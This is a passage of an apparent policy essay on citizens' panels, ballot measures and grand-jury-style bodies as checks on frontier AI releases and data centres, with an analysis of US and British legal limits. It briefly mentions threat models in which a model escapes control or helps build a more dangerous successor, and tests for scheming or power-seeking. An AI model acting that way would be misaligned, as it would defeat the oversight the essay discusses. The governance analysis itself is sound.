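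Courts protect jurors from this sort of pressure, and a panel could be protected in the same ways, by keeping the names private until the vote, making it a crime to approach a member, and drawing the members shortly before they meet. A secret ballot also helps, because someone who buys a vote can't check how the member voted. A permanent panel is more exposed, since its members serve long enough for lobbyists to find out who they are. It could reduce the risk by drawing a smaller group at random from its members for each case.

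Lawful persuasion would be harder to deal with. A developer could run advertisements about patients waiting for its model. Its existing chatbot, which some members probably use every day, could also describe the new model to them favourably. The organisers can't isolate members for a month, but they can give each side its own chapter of the briefing book, as the Korean commission did, so that members at least read both sides' arguments.

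### Models already in use inside the company

A veto over release comes too late for some of the most serious risks, because the developer's staff may already have used the model for months, including for work on the next one. If the danger is that the model will escape control or help to build something more dangerous, keeping it from customers does little to prevent that. A long veto could make matters worse by leaving the company with sole access to its best system.

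A legislature could require the panel's consent before a developer uses a high-risk model internally, rather than only before release. This rule would be easy to draft, but someone inside the company would have to report any breach. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit might be able to do this if the law required them to inform the panel and protected them for doing so.

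Even then, the panel would often be deciding on facts that the developer has good reason to keep secret, and a month is a long time to suspend a tool that a company's engineers use every hour. It would be more practical to let the panel set the conditions for internal use in advance, such as the tests a model must pass before it may work on its successor. The evaluator would then apply those conditions to each new model, which would stay switched off until it passed.

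## Ballot measures and local votes on data centres

A citizens' panel has a veto only if a legislature or a company gives it one. In about half of US states, voters don't have to wait for this, because the state constitution lets them make laws themselves. Many cities have similar rules. The process usually goes like this:

1. Supporters write a law and file it with officials.
2. They collect a required number of voters' signatures by a deadline.
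3. If enough signatures are valid, officials must put the measure on the ballot.
4. If a majority votes yes, it becomes law, and neither the governor nor the companies it covers can veto it.

This is an initiative. In a referendum, voters accept or reject something that a council or legislature has already passed. Some ballot questions are only advisory.

Officials must hold the vote even if they dislike it. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) describes a city that business groups sued for putting a data centre referendum on the ballot. City officials said they "largely agree" with the groups' objections but had no choice. The judge let the vote go ahead, but warned that a court could still invalidate the result. Voters can do only what state and federal law allow, and companies with a lot of money at stake will test those limits.

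### California's chatbot measures

The rules that came closest to binding AI developers by popular vote concerned children's use of chatbots. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill on the subject that the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media had co-sponsored. Lobbyists for OpenAI had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media announced a ballot initiative that month, and OpenAI followed with its own.

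CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's ballot measure largely reflected existing law, while Common Sense's would have banned children from using some AI systems. Under both measures, the one with more yes votes would prevail. OpenAI could therefore have defeated the stricter rules by persuading people to vote for the milder ones, without campaigning against child safety.

The two sponsors merged their measures in January 2026. According to Common Sense Media (2026) and Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*, the combined Parents & Kids Safe AI Act would have required chatbot developers to:

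- use technology that estimates or checks users' ages;
- prevent chatbots from making children emotionally dependent or simulating romance with them;
- give parents control over their children's use;
- stop targeting advertisements at children, and get a parent's consent before selling a child's data;
- undergo independent audits, with the risks to children reported to the state attorney general.

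In March a coalition of child safety and technology groups sent OpenAI a letter asking it to withdraw the measure completely. EPIC (2026), which signed the letter, argued that the measure's protections were too narrow, that it would limit families' ability to sue, and that companies shouldn't write the rules that govern them. The measure does not appear to have reached voters in November.

The complaint about who wrote the rules matters more for an initiative than for an ordinary bill. California's legislature generally can't amend a law that voters passed unless the measure allows it or voters approve the change. A developer that got a weak measure passed could make the rules hard to strengthen later.

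An initiative can also have an effect without a vote. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart had enough signatures for a strict privacy initiative in California, but he withdrew it when the legislature passed a privacy law just before the deadline. Supporters of a citizens' panel could bargain in the same way, but they would first need about 547,000 valid signatures to propose an ordinary law, which usually means paying people to collect them.

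### The data centre votes of 2026

Voters have had much more success restricting data centres than AI models. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 local measures on the ballot on 3 November. Voters favoured limits in 40 of them, passing 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejecting 13 measures that favoured data centres. Nine of the 41 were advisory, including all seven in Illinois. The binding measures included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums.

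The side favouring limits had also won all six votes earlier in the year. On 1 December, however, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, passed two measures approving up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The side favouring limits has therefore won 46 of 49 measures this year. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) lists two more votes due in December, on a 180-day moratorium in Hollis, Maine, and a ban in Mandan, North Dakota.

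The Ohio results below are unofficial. They come from *Eight Ohio Towns Voted to Ban Data Centers Above 25 Megawatts* (AIStockWire, 2026) and, for Trenton, from *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). The Harwood figures come from *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026).

| Place | Vote | Legal effect | What happened to the project |
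|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, Ohio | 60.7% for | Ban above 25 megawatts | Vantage dropped its plan |
| Trenton, Ohio | About 80% for | Ban above 25 megawatts | Prologis sued to keep building |
| Piqua, Ohio | At least 60% for | Ban above 25 megawatts | Unclear, because the city had already signed agreements for a Meta project |
| Granville, Ohio | 82.45% for | Ban above 25 megawatts | Nobody had proposed one |
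| Harwood, North Dakota | 105 for, 325 against | No new review process | Applied Digital's existing project was exempt anyway |
| Clarksville, Arkansas | Approved | City may issue the bonds | Serverfarm's project keeps its financing |

Two towns went further and gave their voters a continuing veto. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters' approval for any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, requires a vote on a data centre at a former car factory site if it would cost more than $450 million. A developer can't avoid these votes by declining to consult anyone, but it could split a project into pieces that fall below the thresholds if the rules don't prevent that.

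### What the companies did next

The vote in Oregon, Ohio, had a clear effect. Vantage, which builds data centres for other companies, said afterwards that its project there would "not move forward as proposed".

A company can challenge a local ban in court, as Prologis has done in Trenton. The city approved plans for its 250-megawatt data centre in 2025, and the company had spent more than $42 million by the time voters banned data centres above 25 megawatts. Prologis sued in federal court nine days after the vote. According to Giella, the company argues that Ohio law protects a developer who receives valid permits and then spends heavily in reliance on them. Residents' lawyers have demanded that the city revoke the company's zoning certificate. If Prologis wins, the ban will apply only to later projects, and developers elsewhere will have a reason to get permits and start building before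 opponents can organise a petition.

A council's refusal can have equally mixed results. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a huge data centre that press reports linked to Amazon. The developer changed the cooling system to use less water and pursued the same site under the county's rules. That October, Microsoft dropped a plan in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the region. In August 2026 a developer near Atlanta dropped its data centre plan and turned to housing, according to WSB-TV's *Developer abandons data center plan in metro Atlanta city* (2026).

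Heatmap, a news site that covers energy, counted at least 25 US data centre projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Most of those cancellations followed protests or council decisions, since public votes on data centres were still rare. There seems to be no comparable figure for 2026 as a whole, or for how many of the projects moved elsewhere, so it is hard to know how much computing power local opposition has prevented rather than relocated.

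### How much of AI a local vote can reach

A 25-megawatt limit is a serious obstacle to training a frontier model in the town that adopts it. If each AI chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 25 megawatts can power about 12,500 chips. The largest training sites have well over 100,000. But a developer can train the same model in another town, and people in Trenton can use it the day it comes out. AIStockWire reports that an 18-building Amazon site lies just outside Trenton's city limits, where the ban doesn't apply.

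A town also cannot easily bargain over how a model behaves. It has authority over land, noise, water and local taxes, so it could demand a quieter cooling system or a financial guarantee. Perry, Ohio, now requires such a guarantee from developers who want tax breaks. But a town probably lacks the power to require that a data centre run only models with a strict safety framework, and it would struggle to check compliance anyway.

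Many local refusals together could slow the whole industry. Ohio already had 125 local moratoriums before November's votes (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). Councils have also responded to the votes. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 2027 less than a week after the elections (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). A shortage of sites would slow every developer that builds in the United States, whether careful or reckless, and give them a reason to build abroad.

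A statewide ban would be harder to avoid than a local one, but it is much harder to get on the ballot. In April, a state board allowed volunteers in rural Ohio to proceed with a proposed constitutional amendment against large data centres. WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026) reported that they needed more than 413,000 valid signatures by 1 July, or roughly 4,600 a day. The amendment doesn't appear to have made the November ballot. In Clarksville, by contrast, opponents forced a vote on each bond measure with 425 signatures.

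State voters can, however, regulate developers directly. The initiative process that created California's privacy agency could also set up a permanent panel with its own budget, require developers to respond to it, or give it a veto over the release of high-risk models. The panel would consider particular models, so millions of voters would not have to judge test results. The law might not survive if Congress overrode state AI laws.

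### Votes with too little deliberation

Voters do not have to hear the evidence before a public vote. A Trenton resident could vote for the ban after studying Prologis's plans for a week or after only seeing a yard sign.

A ballot measure in Harwood would have required an independent review of technical information, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. It was heavily defeated, and its supporters largely blamed the campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Losing campaigns often blame their opponents, and voters may have disliked the extra procedure.

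Better-informed voters might well have reached the same result in most of the other towns. A data centre's noise and demand for water are local, while most of the benefits go elsewhere, as with Sweden's wind farms. A statewide measure on AI models is more worrying, because voters have little direct experience of the models and companies can spend heavily on advertising. Governments have tried two ways of bringing a citizens' panel into such votes.

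#### The panel writes the proposal

In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked 160 citizens, chosen by lottery, to decide whether it needed a new voting system. They studied the subject for most of a year and backed a form of proportional representation by 146 votes to 7. The government had promised to put their proposal to a referendum unchanged.

To pass, the citizens' assembly's proposal needed 60% of the votes across the province and a majority in at least 60% of the 79 electoral districts. In May 2005 it won a majority in 77 districts but only 57.7% of the votes, so it failed. The same share would have passed any of the data centre bans above. Researchers found that voters who knew about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal, so better publicity might have been enough to pass it. A second vote in 2009 drew 39% support.

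Ireland's parliament can't change the constitution without a referendum. A citizens' assembly of 99 members considered the constitutional ban on abortion, and in April 2017, 64% of them voted to allow abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee reviewed the assembly's work, and in May 2018 voters repealed the ban with 66.4% in favour.

An assembly's backing doesn't guarantee that a measure will pass, especially if politicians rewrite the assembly's text. Two further Irish amendments, on family and care, came from a later assembly, but the government weakened the wording on the state's duty to support carers. In March 2024, 67.7% of voters rejected the family amendment and 73.9% rejected the care amendment. The defeat had other causes too, including confusion about what the new wording meant. Even so, a panel that drafts an AI measure should insist that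 its own text go on the ballot.

#### The panel advises the voters

Oregon leaves the drafting of ballot measures to campaigners and has a panel examine the result. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, a cross-section of two dozen voters spends five days on a single measure, according to Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues in *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review*. The panel hears both sides and writes a one-page statement, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to every registered voter.

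One of the first reviews, in 2010, covered a measure to lengthen prison sentences for certain sex offenders and repeat drunk drivers. Of the 24 panel members, 21 opposed it. Gastil and colleagues then ran an online experiment in which some voters read the panel's statement and others didn't. About two thirds of those who hadn't read it planned to vote for the measure, compared with about 40% of those who had. Those who read it also knew more about the issue. A separate telephone survey linked use of the statement to voting choices, though some results were mixed.

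The measure passed anyway, with about 57% of the vote. A statement can influence only the voters who read it, and CIRCLE, a research centre on civic education, reports that nearly half of Oregon's voters were aware of the reviews in 2012. The evidence that the reviews increase voters' knowledge is stronger than the evidence that they change results. Philanthropy Northwest's *Bright Spot in Oregon* notes that researchers found the increase in knowledge again in 2012 and 2014.

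None of the 2026 data centre votes appears to have had such a review. One would have suited California's chatbot measure well. Twenty-four Californians could have questioned OpenAI and EPIC about the limits on lawsuits, then given every voter a one-page summary of their conclusions.

Oregon's reviews depend on private money, according to Scholars Strategy Network, which also describes a Massachusetts bill that would have used the state budget instead. For a measure on AI, developers would be the private donors with the most money and the most interest in the outcome, so public funding would be much safer.

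## Legal and democratic limits on giving a citizens' panel the last word

Congress couldn't simply pass a law that lets 100 Americans chosen by lottery decide whether OpenAI may release a model. The US Constitution limits who may exercise federal power and when speech may be blocked in advance. No court appears to have ruled on a citizens' panel with this kind of power, so lawyers have to reason from cases about coal prices, health insurance and film censors.

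### Private people with federal power

Congress may not give governmental power to private people unless an official supervises them. In the leading case, *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court objected that these producers' interests often conflicted with those of the companies they would regulate.

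Congress then passed a law under which boards of coal companies only proposed minimum prices, and a government agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld the law in 1940.

The Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) shows how light the supervision can be. Every quarter a private non-profit company estimates the cost of subsidies for phone and internet services. The Federal Communications Commission uses the estimates to set the share of revenue (25.2% in early 2022) that phone companies must pay into a fund. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, complained that the commission rubber-stamped the estimates. Six justices held that this didn't matter, because the estimates couldn't take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

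A commerce secretary could therefore accept all of a panel's findings without breaking the rule, as long as the secretary was free to reject them.

It would be riskier to let a panel's finding take effect if the secretary does nothing. Under the commission's rules, the phone companies' share counts as approved if the commission takes no action for 14 days after publishing it. The Supreme Court accepted this only because the commission had by then reviewed the estimates and set the figure itself. If a panel's ban became law because the secretary failed to act, no official would have made a decision, so the law should require the secretary's signature.

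The official also needs to be free to disagree. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing, and told the Federal Trade Commission to approve any rule consistent with the statute. A federal appeals court struck down this arrangement in 2022 because the commission couldn't reject a rule merely for being bad policy. Congress amended the law within weeks to let the commission change the rules, and appeals courts then upheld the rule-writing part.

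A citizens' panel has a better case than the coal producers had, since its members wouldn't be regulating their competitors. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson also doubts that the ban on private delegation is a separate constitutional rule, as the Federalist Society notes in its summary of the 2025 case. But hers was one vote, and a developer facing a six-month delay would argue that the panel's power violates the ban.

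### Who appoints the members

Congress could try to avoid that problem by making the panel part of the government, but the Constitution also controls how federal officers are appointed. A person with a continuing federal position and significant authority is an officer. The president appoints the most senior officers with the Senate's consent, and Congress may let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint the others, but the Constitution doesn't mention choosing officers by lottery.

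The most useful precedent is *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), which concerned a panel of 16 volunteer medical experts. If the panel rates a preventive service highly enough, most health insurers must cover it at no charge to the patient. Employers who objected to covering an HIV-prevention drug argued that the experts were senior officers whom the Senate should have confirmed. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that they were junior officers whom the health secretary could appoint, because the secretary could dismiss them at will and block their recommendations.

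An AI panel could copy this arrangement, with organisers drawing the names and the commerce secretary formally appointing those people. It is unclear whether a court would accept an appointment in which the secretary had no choice of names. The secretary could also dismiss members at will, including those about to vote no. Less than two weeks after *Braidwood*, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., postponed the experts' next meeting.

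A temporary panel might avoid the appointment rules. In 1890 the Supreme Court held that a merchant who helped customs officials value a particular shipment wasn't an officer, because he worked only occasionally and had no lasting position. Forty people who meet once about one model seem to be in a similar position. A permanent panel could start work much faster, but it looks more like a government office.

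### A release ban as a restraint on speech

American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that stop speech before it happens. It is unsettled whether releasing a model counts as speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, and the text people produce with a model, but probably not the weights, which nobody reads. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that a model's outputs are speech, not conduct. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions. An appeals court is reviewing a Minnesota law on AI-made fake nudes, but in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) expects the case to settle mainly what a company must know or intend before it is liable.

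In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) sensibly advises building free-speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. Mark and Scher list four: the law must set clear standards, the decision must come promptly, a court must be able to review it, and the government must carry the burden of justifying a refusal. Two of the main cases concerned a Maryland board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them, and a minister in Birmingham, Alabama, who led a civil rights march without a permit.

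These protections would substantially change the design of a release veto. The Supreme Court threw out the minister's conviction under a Birmingham law that let officials refuse a march for reasons as vague as public welfare or convenience. A law that let a panel block any model to which most members "object" would give the members even more discretion than those officials had. It would be legally safer to ask members whether the evaluator's results show a specific danger, such as a serious chance that the model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, and whether that danger is too great to accept.

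A rule that kept a model off the market until the panel consented could block its release indefinitely. Because free-speech law requires prompt decisions, it favours the default that developers prefer, which is to allow release unless the panel objects in time.

The panel as a whole would also have to publish its reasons so that a judge could review them, though members could still vote by secret ballot. Government lawyers would have to defend those reasons with evidence. Many licensing proposals instead require the developer to prove that its model is safe, and that requirement would be hard to defend if courts treat releasing a model as speech.

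A court would be more lenient if the restriction had nothing to do with what a model says. Mark and Scher argue that tests for scheming or power-seeking are aimed at conduct. Tests for biological weapons are harder to defend because they look for dangerous text. The government would have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule, which Mark and Scher think it could do. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proof that an attack was imminent. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is less optimistic about models whose weights anyone can download, and sees only a narrow path to regulating them.

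A panel that blocked a model for its political opinions would almost certainly lose in court. McMullan and Frazier see a free-speech problem in regulating AI models' constitutions. That problem would also threaten a panel that chose a constitution for every developer, because these documents are largely about values.

The current arrangements have their own free-speech problem. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. A panel that had to apply a written standard, meet a deadline and publish its reasons would leave less room for political retaliation than an order that takes a model offline in ninety minutes.

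### Clear authority from Congress

An agency couldn't decide on its own to set up a panel with a veto. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency claimed that its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" let it push electricity companies from coal towards gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court held that such a large change needed clear permission from Congress. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

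Mark and Scher found no agency with general power over frontier models, and they explain why two likely sources of authority are inadequate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's AI testing centre, can write voluntary standards but can't punish anyone for ignoring them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied partly on the Defense Production Act, but Congress wrote that law to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep products off the market.

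Overcoming this obstacle requires a statute that names the official who may stop a release, states the grounds for doing so and describes the panel's part in the decision. Such a statute may be hard to pass. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### State panels and federal override

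States have more freedom to experiment because the federal rules on delegation and appointments don't apply to them. A veto created by California's voters would still have to satisfy the state's own constitution and the First Amendment, but the greater danger is that Congress would override it.

Congress has come close to suspending state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill would have paused them for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The table shows what has happened since, mostly as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

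| Federal proposal or action | Effect on state AI laws | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Justice Department lawyers sue states, and states with "onerous" laws lose some broadband money | No court has settled whether the states' laws must give way |
| Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | Claims that laws like Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal rules | Still a proposal |
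| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Overrides laws that specifically regulate model development, for three years | A discussion draft, from which the FRONTIER Act grew |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bars new state duties on developers over risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Not passed, and its sponsors are rewriting it |
| Lori Trahan's revision of that bill, November 2026 | Overrides only state laws that protect people less than the bill does | A proposal for the next Congress |

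A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, as EPIC's director, Alan Butler, pointed out within days of the December order. But the threat of a lawsuit can be enough to make a state change its law. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law before any judge had ruled.

The wording of a federal statute would determine what a state panel could do. The June draft left state laws on distributing or offering AI systems in place, so a veto over release had a fair chance of surviving, but a veto over training runs had almost none. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that the two are hard to separate, because a rule about what a company may offer can force it to retrain the model. Brad Carson, head of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes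 three-year preemption of state laws* that the draft would turn a minimum for state protections into a maximum.

If California required developers to answer a panel's recommendations on their safety frameworks, the July bill would probably bar the requirement as a new duty on risk transparency. Oddly, the bill might not bar a release veto, which is a far greater burden but doesn't fit neatly into any of the three barred categories. A developer would argue that the veto conflicts with the federal system as a whole, and might well win. Under Trahan's revision, both laws would have a good chance of surviving if a court agreed they were more protective. Democrats take control of the House in January, which should help her version there, but it would still need to pass the Senate and get the president's signature.

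### What a British statute could do

The British Parliament could create a panel with a binding veto by passing an ordinary Act. No court could strike the Act down for delegating power to private people or for choosing members by lottery. Judges could declare that the Act breached the right to free expression, but it would stay in force until Parliament changed it. Judges could also quash a decision by the panel if it had acted unfairly or gone beyond its powers.

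Since the late 1990s, Parliament has let an unelected committee of nine people at the Bank of England set interest rates. The Treasury can overrule the committee only in extreme economic circumstances, and needs Parliament's approval to do so for more than 28 days. It appears never to have tried to overrule the committee. Parliament could give the technology secretary a similarly limited power to overrule an AI panel.

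An ordinary Act would give the panel little protection, because the next Parliament could repeal it by a simple majority. A government that lost patience with the panel could abolish it in a few months, and a developer that disliked the panel could lobby the government to do so.

### Lafont and Landemore on blind deference

Even a country that can legally give a panel the last word may have good reasons not to. The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes the best-known case against doing so in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). She argues that a panel's members resemble the public when they arrive, but they hear evidence and change their minds, so their final opinion is no longer the public's. Everyone else must obey a conclusion they didn't reach, without knowing whether they would have changed their minds too. Lafont calls this blind deference and thinks it is incompatible with self-government.

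The Mongolian poll on constitutional change, which roughly halved support for a second chamber in one weekend, illustrates her point. If the poll had been binding, a herder who still wanted the second chamber would have had to accept the result because a few hundred strangers had met in the capital. Voters also defer to politicians, but they can compare candidates' programmes beforehand and remove a politician who disappoints them, whereas they can't vote out a panel, which has usually disbanded by then.

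Landemore replies in *Open Democracy* (2020) that election is only one way of choosing representatives, and not an especially equal one. It favours people who are rich, confident or well connected, while a lottery gives everyone the same chance. She argues that a lottery makes representation democratic, but that this representation is legitimate only if a majority has authorised the system, for instance in a referendum. Outsiders must also be able to follow the panel's work, send it proposals and challenge its results.

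Each person's equal chance of being selected is very small. If the United States held ten panels of 100 people every year, 60,000 people would serve over 60 years. With about 270 million adults, each would have roughly a 1 in 4,500 chance of ever serving, and population turnover would lower it further. Landemore could fairly answer that most people's chance of entering Congress is even smaller and depends heavily on money.

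Suppose a developer wants to release a model that could help attackers shut down hospitals. At Anthropic, a board makes the decision, and the public elects neither the founders nor the trustees who choose its directors. If the government reviews the model, voters can eventually remove the president, but they can't judge a review framework they have never seen. The public already defers blindly in both cases. A panel that published its reasons would at least let people see why they had to wait for the model or live with its risks.

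That would weaken Lafont's argument if she were defending the present system, but she wants decisions that the whole public can debate and contest. She could also point out that nobody mistakes a board's decision for the will of the people. If a panel approved the model and a hospital later lost its records to an attacker, the developer would say that the public had consented. This could end a debate that would have stayed open if a board had approved the model.

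Landemore's case is also weaker for AI than for climate policy or abortion. It depends on openness, and the most important evidence about a dangerous model may be secret. If 100 people see the test results but can say publicly only that the results were alarming, other citizens have to take their word for it.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the panel can delay a release but not forbid it permanently. Lafont accepts panels that challenge a decision and force a wider debate, and a six-month delay does roughly that. Britain's unelected House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year on much the same reasoning. A delay has drawbacks, but the company can still release the model afterwards, whereas nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The case for letting a panel delay a release is therefore stronger than the case for letting it give final approval.

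### Designs that could survive

A law could require an official to adopt the panel's finding unless the official gives reasons not to:

> Within ten days of the panel's finding, the secretary must sign an order adopting it, or publish reasons for rejecting or changing it.

The secretary signs and may disagree on the merits, so the clause avoids the problem that the coal and horse-racing laws had. It still puts pressure on the secretary, whose name goes on any decision to overrule a cross-section of the public. The law should also limit how long the developer must wait for the signature. Otherwise, a secretary could impose a ban by delaying, without ever having to defend it in court.

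Congress has used a stronger default for closing military bases, which almost no member wanted to support publicly. From 1991 to 2005, an independent commission drew up four lists of bases to close. The president could accept or reject each list only as a whole, and an accepted list took effect unless Congress passed a law against it within 45 days. All four lists took effect. The president had appointed the commissioners, so they were on firmer legal ground than people chosen by lottery would be. But the all-or-nothing choice would suit a citizens' panel, because it would prevent ministries from picking out the easy proposals, which is what happened with the French climate convention.

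Requiring an official to answer the panel raises hardly any constitutional difficulty, because the official still makes the whole decision. Lafont should have little objection either, since the published answer gives everyone else something to argue about. The requirement has the usual weakness that the official can write a competent reply and still let the developer go ahead.

The panel's finding could also go to a vote. The United States has no national referendum, so a federal panel would have to send its proposal to Congress, which could promise to vote on it by a fixed date, though either chamber could later change its rules and break the promise. States with ballot initiatives could ask their voters directly. Britain could hold a binding referendum, as it did in 2011, when voters rejected a new voting system that the law would have obliged a minister to introduce after a yes vote.

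No country could hold a vote on every new model, but voters could decide once on the panel's powers and the risk threshold it must apply. The panel would then judge individual models against that threshold. This would provide the majority authorisation Landemore asks for. It would only partly meet Lafont's objection, because voters would still have to trust 100 strangers to apply the threshold they had chosen.

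## Which mechanisms reach fast and secret decisions

Most of the mechanisms described so far work only if somebody outside the company or the White House knows that a decision is coming, and often nobody does. A developer can start using a new model internally without telling anyone, and a president can abandon an order on AI a few hours before the planned signing.

### The routes compared

| Route | Time needed to act | Access to non-public facts | Before or after the decision | Who enforces it |
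|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company promise | Days for a user vote, weeks for a panel | Whatever the company shares | Before, if the company asks | Mostly nobody |
| Charter clause | Hours for a director, weeks for a panel | Full for the director, little for the panel | Before | The trust that holds the panel's share, in court |
| Duty to consult | Months | What the official publishes | Before a new rule, but after most company decisions | Campaign groups and companies, in court |
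| Notice-and-comment | Ten months in California's case | What the agency publishes | Before a new rule, but after most company decisions | People and companies the rule harms, in court |
| Licence condition | Months to write, days to apply | Test results, for the agency | Before the licensed step | The agency |
| Contract condition | Months to write, days to apply | What the supplier certifies | Before the purchase, often after release | The purchasing agency and whistleblowers |
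| Release veto | About 30 days with a permanent panel | The evaluator's results | Before release, after internal deployment | A regulator or court |
| Public vote | Months | None | Usually after | Local officials and courts |

Directors, officials and presidents can act within hours and see secret facts, but they are not chosen by lottery. Citizens need weeks to deliberate, and they mostly work from what others have decided to publish. The June 2026 export controls, which took two models offline in ninety minutes, are an extreme case of a fast decision in which the public had no role.

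Licences, contracts and charter clauses are a partial exception to this pattern because people can debate a condition for months before an official applies it in a day. The August 2026 forum essay on what an AI assembly should decide divides the work similarly, with citizens setting limits beforehand and reviewing decisions afterwards, while specialists and officials handle the emergency. It leaves open how the assembly would learn that someone had crossed those limits.

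### Four ways to deliberate slowly and act fast

#### Rules with measurable triggers

A panel could decide months in advance what a developer must do if a measurement passes a set level. The think tank IFP proposed a rule of this kind in August 2026 for AI systems that automate AI research. Analysts would work out which activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that exceeded a threshold would face incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research or into wider use of existing AI. As with licences, a citizens' panel could choose the acceptable level of risk and let the analysts set the thresholds.

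It is hard to tell whether a company has exceeded such a threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models.

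If a panel had set the trigger at 1.5 times, Anthropic could have cited 1.4 and carried on, while a critic could have cited 2. The rule would have to fix the method in advance, or name the person who decides when the range includes values above and below the trigger. It should also specify who gets the benefit of the doubt, which is a question about values that a panel could answer well.

#### A permanent panel with confidential access

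A permanent panel could reduce the risk of leaks by drawing 12 of its members by lot to read the evidence in a secure room. They could meet within a day or two if they were already trained.

A group that small is a poor sample of public opinion. If 55% of the public would object to something, the chance that at least seven of 12 randomly chosen people object is only 53%. The 12 should therefore judge whether the facts meet a rule that the whole panel has already adopted, much as a trial jury does. They shouldn't decide afresh how much risk the country will accept.

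#### An automatic pause while the panel sits

South Korea's panel on Shin-Gori 5 and 6 had time to deliberate because construction had already stopped. American courts can also halt an activity before deliberating, and they can do it much faster. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing from the other side, if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order normally expires after 14 days, by which time the judge should have held a hearing with both sides.

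An AI law could copy this. If an evaluator reported that a model had passed a threshold, the developer would have to stop using it to build its successor for 14 days, but could still use it for ordinary work. If the panel reached no decision by then, the pause would end. The deadline prevents an undecided panel from prolonging the pause indefinitely, but it also gives the developer a reason to answer questions slowly, so the law should suspend the deadline while the developer's evidence is late, as EU merger law does.

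Whoever can start the pause would come under heavy pressure not to. An evaluator that depends on the developer's goodwill for access might hesitate to delay the developer's research by two weeks, so a state official should be able to start the pause too.

#### Review afterwards, with penalties

When nobody could have deliberated in time, a panel can still examine the decision later. It could judge whether the company stayed within the limits, and a regulator or court would then set the penalty. Later review suits secret decisions fairly well because the need for secrecy often fades within a few months.

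The penalty has to be large to deter a developer. If a developer gains $250 million by starting a month early and has a one in four chance of being caught, only a fine above $1 billion would deter it. California's frontier AI law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is about 38 minutes of revenue at the $14 billion a year that Anthropic was earning in February 2026. No fine helps much if the decision has already caused a catastrophe, so later review can only back up the other three designs.

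### Lessons from grand juries

The federal grand jury is the closest American precedent for a group of ordinary people that meets in secret and can compel evidence. A court draws 16 to 23 citizens from voter rolls and similar lists, usually for up to 18 months. The jurors can subpoena documents and witnesses. A juror who reveals the proceedings can go to jail. A prosecutor who wants to charge someone with a serious federal crime normally needs at least 12 jurors to find probable cause.

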